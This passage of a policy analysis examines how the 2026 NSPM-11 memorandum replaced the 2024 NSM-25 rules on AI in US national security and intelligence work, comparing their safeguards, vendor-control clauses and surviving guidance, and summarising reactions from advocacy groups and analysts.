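The Attorney General's procedures do apply if an agency fine-tunes a model on information it has collected about US persons, or connects the model to that information. They can also apply to prompts. If a model returns information that the agency doesn't already hold, and an analyst copies, saves or uses it, the agency should presume that it has collected it. Agencies must also coordinate with the Justice Department and ODNI before modifying a model with data obtained under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Under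 the guidance, agencies need only consider what documentation, "if any", they should keep of prompts designed to return information about US persons.

In *The Collection Fallacy*, Feldman (2026) argues that the part on fine-tuning treats a model like a database. Defense Department procedures, for instance, generally let an agency keep unevaluated information about US persons for no more than five years. An agency can delete a document from a database by that deadline, but it can't reliably remove the document's influence from a trained model without retraining it. Feldman expects cautious agencies to give up on adapting models themselves and buy commercial ones that they can't properly inspect. Feldman proposes lighter treatment for models shown not to reveal personal information.

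Feldman identifies a real practical difficulty but overstates it in concluding that agencies will be "unable" to fine-tune models. The guidance allows fine-tuning for an authorised purpose, and requires compliance with the rules on querying and retention only "where applicable". Feldman plausibly replies that agency lawyers will be reluctant to rely on those two words. Some caution is also reasonable because models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. The lawyers were supposed to review the guidance every six months, but Feldman reported in July 2026 that no revision had been publicly issued.

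### Whether the rules slowed adoption

Others worried that the 2024 rules might restrict agencies too much. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in Just Security that China would not respect American limits. Pugh wanted officials to keep reviewing the prohibited and high-impact categories to avoid ruling out valuable uses. The Trump administration later revoked the rules because it considered them too restrictive, Breaking Defense reported.

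Biden's officials had argued that safeguards would speed up adoption. National security adviser Jake Sullivan said that "uncertainty breeds caution" in his speech introducing NSM-25, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024). He gave the example of the early railways, where safety standards let trains run faster. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, made the same comparison in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). CSIS had earlier suggested a more ordinary reason why the officials might be right, which is that government staff avoid new tools when they fear breaking a rule they don't know about.

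This is a good argument for a clear list of prohibited uses but a weaker one for the minimum practices, since an impact assessment and an independent evaluation take time even when everyone knows the rules. The officials who made the argument had little chance to test it. AIP, a physics organisation that follows science policy, pointed out that most of NSM-25's deadlines fell after Biden left office. The deadline for the minimum practices passed three months into President Trump's term, and the rules were no longer in force less than 14 months later.

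## The 2026 memorandum that replaced it, and what still applies

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. Section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The rescission took effect immediately, but officials had 90 days to write new rules for AI in national security systems. Intelligence agencies therefore lost the presidential list of banned uses and required safeguards before they had a new one, and it isn't clear how much other guidance the memorandum rescinded.

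### The four pillars

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to the Defense Department, the IC and other agencies with a national security role. It organizes their AI policy under four "pillars".

The first two, adoption and adaptation, cover how quickly agencies take up AI and where they get it. Agencies must look for missions where AI would help, remove "unnecessary barriers" to using it, and give staff the most advanced models "without delay". They should normally start from commercial or open-source technology from a range of suppliers, and build or customise their own where security or the mission rules that out.

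The third pillar, assurance, requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one maintains its performance in varied conditions, including some its designers did not intend. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards set objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor and correct the system. Agencies must test for security and functionality, and the DNI and the Defense Department had until 3 October 2026 to submit standard testing methods to the White House.

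Under the fourth pillar, accountability, agencies may not develop or use AI for censorship, for surveillance that is unlawful or "unauthorized", or to "embed ideological bias". Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance. The memorandum defines the four technical terms but none of the three banned activities. The ban on unlawful surveillance repeats existing law, though "unauthorized" might also cover surveillance that the law allows but an agency's own rules do not.

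"Ideological bias" is the hardest of the three to define. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, cites a July 2025 executive order against federal use of models with "ideological biases or social agendas", and accuses NSM-25 of imposing "ideological mandates". Officials relying on that background would probably read the ban as aimed at political slant in a model's answers. The term could also cover a model that treats people as suspicious because of what they believe.

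### How its protections compare with the 2020 Principles

NSPM-11 has more legal force than the 2020 Principles because agencies have to follow a presidential directive. But it covers some of the same subjects in much less detail.

| 2020 Principles | Nearest provision in NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| Respect for the law, rights and human dignity | AI use must be consistent with the Constitution, civil liberties and privacy law |
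| Transparency and accountability | Commanders and agency heads are accountable, but there is no commitment to tell the public anything |
| Identifying and mitigating bias | A ban on using AI to embed "ideological bias" |
| Human judgment, especially where rights are at stake | A duty to keep systems controllable |
| Reliable, accurate and secure AI | Testing, security and supplier rules, in far more detail than in 2020 |
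| Staying informed by science and technology | Hiring, training, research and a reserve of outside AI experts |

The change on bias matters most for intelligence work. The 2020 Principles committed agencies to looking for bias, including unintended bias. NSPM-11 forbids using AI "to" embed ideological bias. That wording suggests the rule covers only deliberate bias, so skewed training data would not obviously break it. An agency could comply without checking whether its model makes more mistakes about one ethnic group than another.

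The privacy group EPIC objected to a different phrase, the memorandum's reference to laws protecting the privacy of "American citizens". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that such protections also cover noncitizens who count as US persons. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but the practical effect is probably small. NSPM-11 must be carried out "consistent with applicable law", so a green card holder keeps whatever protection the privacy rules already gave. An official who reads only the memorandum could still overlook that protection.

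### The watchlist model under NSPM-11

The hypothetical model that ranks people for a terrorist watchlist would probably not violate any of the three bans. Scoring people's posts doesn't stop them from posting, so the agency would deny that it was censoring anyone, even if some people became more careful about what they wrote. The surveillance would be lawful if the agency had authority to collect the posts. The team expects the model to penalise some religious speech but did not build it for that purpose, and lawyers could argue over whether religious language is "ideological".

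The assurance pillar requires testing but sets no pass mark. A reliable system is one that performs "as required", so much depends on what the agency requires. If the requirement is to catch 90 of every 100 real threats, the model meets it even though it wrongly flags roughly 10,000 people. NSPM-11 also doesn't require the benefits to outweigh the harms, and it doesn't stop one analyst from confirming scores in batches. The agency's head would be accountable for respecting civil liberties, but would have no particular step to cite as proof.

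The new bans do not clearly cover even a version that ranked people only by their lawful religious or political posts, which the 2024 rules would have prohibited. The agency would have to look for a limit in the Constitution, the Privacy Act and its own policies.

NSPM-11 is much stricter about the contractor. Suppose the contractor remotely updated the model to change how it weighs religious vocabulary and reduce the false flags. If the change was material and made without the government's knowledge and approval, the contractor would have done what the memorandum directs agencies to make impossible, even though the change helped the people being scored.

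### Vendors that can restrict or disable a system

Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The final condition could apply only to modification or to all of these acts. The fact sheet applies it to all of them, which is more sensible, since an agency may well want a vendor to shut down a compromised system.

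Section 3(b) requires the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary), the DNI and other agency heads to direct, as far as the law permits, the termination of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. This includes companies working as subcontractors. Agencies can terminate "for default", which normally means the contractor failed to perform, or "for convenience", which requires no fault.

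An agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as an urgent operation or testing, and must personally report each one to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. NSPM-11 calls this a waiver process. It lets an agency keep a supplier it would otherwise have to drop, unlike the 2024 waivers, which let an agency skip a safeguard on its own use of AI.

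The obvious background is a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Nguyen and Horowitz recount in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The department, which wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute had become a legal battle by the time the president signed NSPM-11.

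It is less clear whether the clauses apply to a company that only sets terms of use. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reads section 3(b) as ordering agencies to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text supports that reading if a contractual limit counts as a way to "prevent use", or if refusing a use obstructs rapid adoption. On a narrower reading, the clauses cover only technical control over a system already in service. A company that states its limits before signing and cannot switch the system off afterwards has arguably done nothing inconsistent with the policy.

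The narrower rule is easy to defend, because an analyst shouldn't lose a tool mid-operation over a commercial disagreement. The broader rule is awkward because the memorandum also criticizes dependence on single vendors, and an agency becomes more dependent on its remaining suppliers each time it drops a capable one.

### What the rescission removed

NSPM-11 doesn't define "associated guidance". The phrase could mean only what the White House issued alongside or under NSM-25, or also what agencies wrote to carry it out. Section 3(e) favours the narrower meaning. It requires the heads of IC agencies to update "all relevant policies and guidance" once the new guidance is out, which would make little sense if the president had already cancelled those policies.

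**The 2024 AI Framework** almost certainly no longer applies, and neither do its prohibitions, minimum practices and inventories, or the DNI's duty to publish the number of waivers. The White House issued the Framework together with NSM-25, and it is hard to think of anything that fits the phrase "associated guidance" better. The counterargument is that section 3(f) does not name the Framework, which was a separate document that a committee could amend without changing NSM-25.

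It is less clear whether the interim guidance on foundation models still applies. The White House published it a few weeks after NSM-25, arguably as part of the same effort. But it explains how the privacy procedures under Executive Order 12333 apply to AI models, and those procedures don't depend on NSM-25. In July 2026, Feldman still discussed the guidance as a constraint on agencies. If the guidance did lapse, the procedures would remain, but each agency's lawyers would have to decide for themselves when acquiring a model counts as collecting the data inside it.

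**ICD 505**, the DNI's directive, probably survives as a whole. The DNI issued it to carry out a statute as well as the 2024 rules, and Congress requires the DNI to have AI policies with or without NSM-25. If section 3(f) had cancelled ICD 505, the DNI would have needed to replace it to comply with the law. The CAIOs, the model registry, the audits and the duty to adhere to the 2020 ethics guidance can all operate without NSM-25.

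It is unclear whether the clauses of ICD 505 that cite NSM-25 still apply. One requires the IC's risk management framework to include at least the 2024 restrictions and minimum practices. If the DNI adopted those rules as they stood, they still bind the IC on the DNI's authority even though the president has withdrawn them. NSPM-11 gives this reading some support because it does not impair the authority that the law grants to agency heads. Another reading is that the clause lapses because the document it refers to has been rescinded.

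The second reading is probably stronger, because the DNI's directives must be consistent with the president's orders, and the president rescinded the 2024 rules as a burden on adoption. A DNI who wanted to keep some of the rules would be safer writing them into a revised directive. Until then, an agency lawyer who favours a particular system has a respectable argument for ignoring them, and if the post of IC CAIO is still vacant, it isn't clear who would object.

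ODNI issued the 2020 Principles and Ethics Framework four years before NSM-25, so neither was written to implement it. The 2024 AI Framework cited the ethics framework in a footnote, but that hardly makes the older document guidance associated with NSM-25. The Trump administration's budget office also referred agencies to the 2020 Principles in M-25-21. Both documents remain advisory, except where the statute or ICD 505 gives them more force.

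The statute, section 3334m, is unchanged, so the DNI's policies must still be consistent with the 2020 guidance or its successor. The testing standards that Congress ordered in December 2025 are also still due, and the DNI could sensibly combine that work with the testing methods that NSPM-11 requires.

### Why the public web page doesn't settle it

On 7 July 2026, a month after the rescission, the Intelligence Community's public page on AI still listed the 2020 Principles, the 2020 Ethics Framework, the 2024 AI Framework and the interim guidance. By 21 November the Intelligence Community had retitled all four, and the 2024 document appeared as the "Framework to Advance SI Governance and Risk Management in National Security".

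The new titles follow from Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026; order number from Mills, 2026, *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*). Agencies must use the new term in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but old rules, contracts and grants are exempt (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. For now, existing legal definitions are unchanged, so the order does not affect which systems the AI rules cover (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*).

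The retitling does not show that the 2024 AI Framework is still in force. Someone edited the page after the rescission and kept the entry, but a simpler explanation is that staff replaced one term with another because an order required it. The IC made the change sooner than some agencies, which Giella found still using "AI" in December. A web page cannot restore rules that a president has withdrawn. The listing could still mislead an employee or contractor into following the old rules, which would probably do little harm, or lead the public to believe that the old protections apply.

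### The rules that were due in September

NSPM-11 gave the director of the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems until 3 September 2026 to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets out the committee's structure and cybersecurity role. The director and the committee had to consult the heads of relevant IC elements and include reporting requirements in the policy. As of early December 2026 the policy did not appear to be public. The committee may have issued it privately, since NSPM-11 does not require publication.

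The policy should "maximize consistency" with M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". If its drafters follow M-25-21 closely, agencies would again have to test high-impact systems and assess their impact, and the watchlist model would probably count as high-impact. The 2024 list of bans would probably not return, because M-25-21 relies on safeguards for high-impact uses. The drafters also have to decide how to handle M-25-21's exemption of IC elements from those safeguards. If they copied it, IC elements would have the fewest obligations even though their uses of AI are the most sensitive.

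A classified annex was due on the same day. The White House does not have to announce it, and the annex could add limits on AI use or permit uses that the public text leaves in doubt.

ODNI has also been working on its own rules. On 26 March 2026, ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* (2026) described the first year of a technology programme under Tulsi Gabbard, then DNI. MeriTalk quoted ODNI as saying that the programme included continuing work on "the policy framework, governance, and standards" needed to speed up AI. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026) reported that the framework would cover AI for cybersecurity and other tools.

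Those accounts predate NSPM-11 and describe unfinished work, so they don't show whether ODNI meant to revise ICD 505 or to replace the 2020 ethics guidance. A framework on buying and securing AI could coexist with the 2020 Principles, but if ODNI issued it as successor ethics guidance, the statute would require the DNI's policies to meet it.

### The case for NSPM-11 and the case against

The administration argues that earlier rules imposed "undue bureaucracy" while rivals used military and intelligence AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. It places responsibility in a chain of command that runs from voters through the president to the people who carry out a mission. This approach has some merit, since a commander who must answer for a result may take more care than one who only has to complete the required paperwork.

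There is little evidence that the 2024 rules slowed anyone down. The fact sheet highlights agreements that the Defense Department announced in May 2026 with eight leading AI companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks. NSM-25 was still in force then, so the rules did not prevent the agreements, though they may have delayed them. The agreements also don't show how quickly agencies cleared particular uses.

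Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the memorandum. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, praising the focus on technical staff, secure computing, testing and updated guidance for autonomous weapons. His statement doesn't mention the prohibitions or minimum practices that the US president had just rescinded. It is better read as support for building the government's technical capacity than as a judgment that the old safeguards were unnecessary.

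EPIC focused more on what the memorandum removed. It accused the White House of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights while telling agencies little about how to protect them, and contrasted this with the concrete steps in the 2024 framework. In June, the administration could have replied that the detailed policy was still to come, but that reply has weakened with each month since the September deadline.

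Two writers at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, took positions in between. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, sees the memorandum as an attempt to manage dependence on technology that the government neither built nor controls. Nguyen approves of bringing testing in-house and making assurance a term of the contract, but thinks the memorandum leaves open who decides which uses are acceptable, a question raised by the dispute with Anthropic. Nguyen wants Congress to put into law both the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the arrangements for assurance and accountability.

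Michael Horowitz, a former Defense Department official, sees "more continuity than change" in the policy itself. His main doubt is whether this White House will carry it out, and he asks how the country gains by losing a leading AI company's technology. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) instead describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

Horowitz's view is persuasive for military AI, where both administrations wanted responsible commanders and tested systems. It is less persuasive for intelligence work, because NSPM-11 has no equivalent of the 2024 duties to weigh benefits against risks and look for harmful bias.
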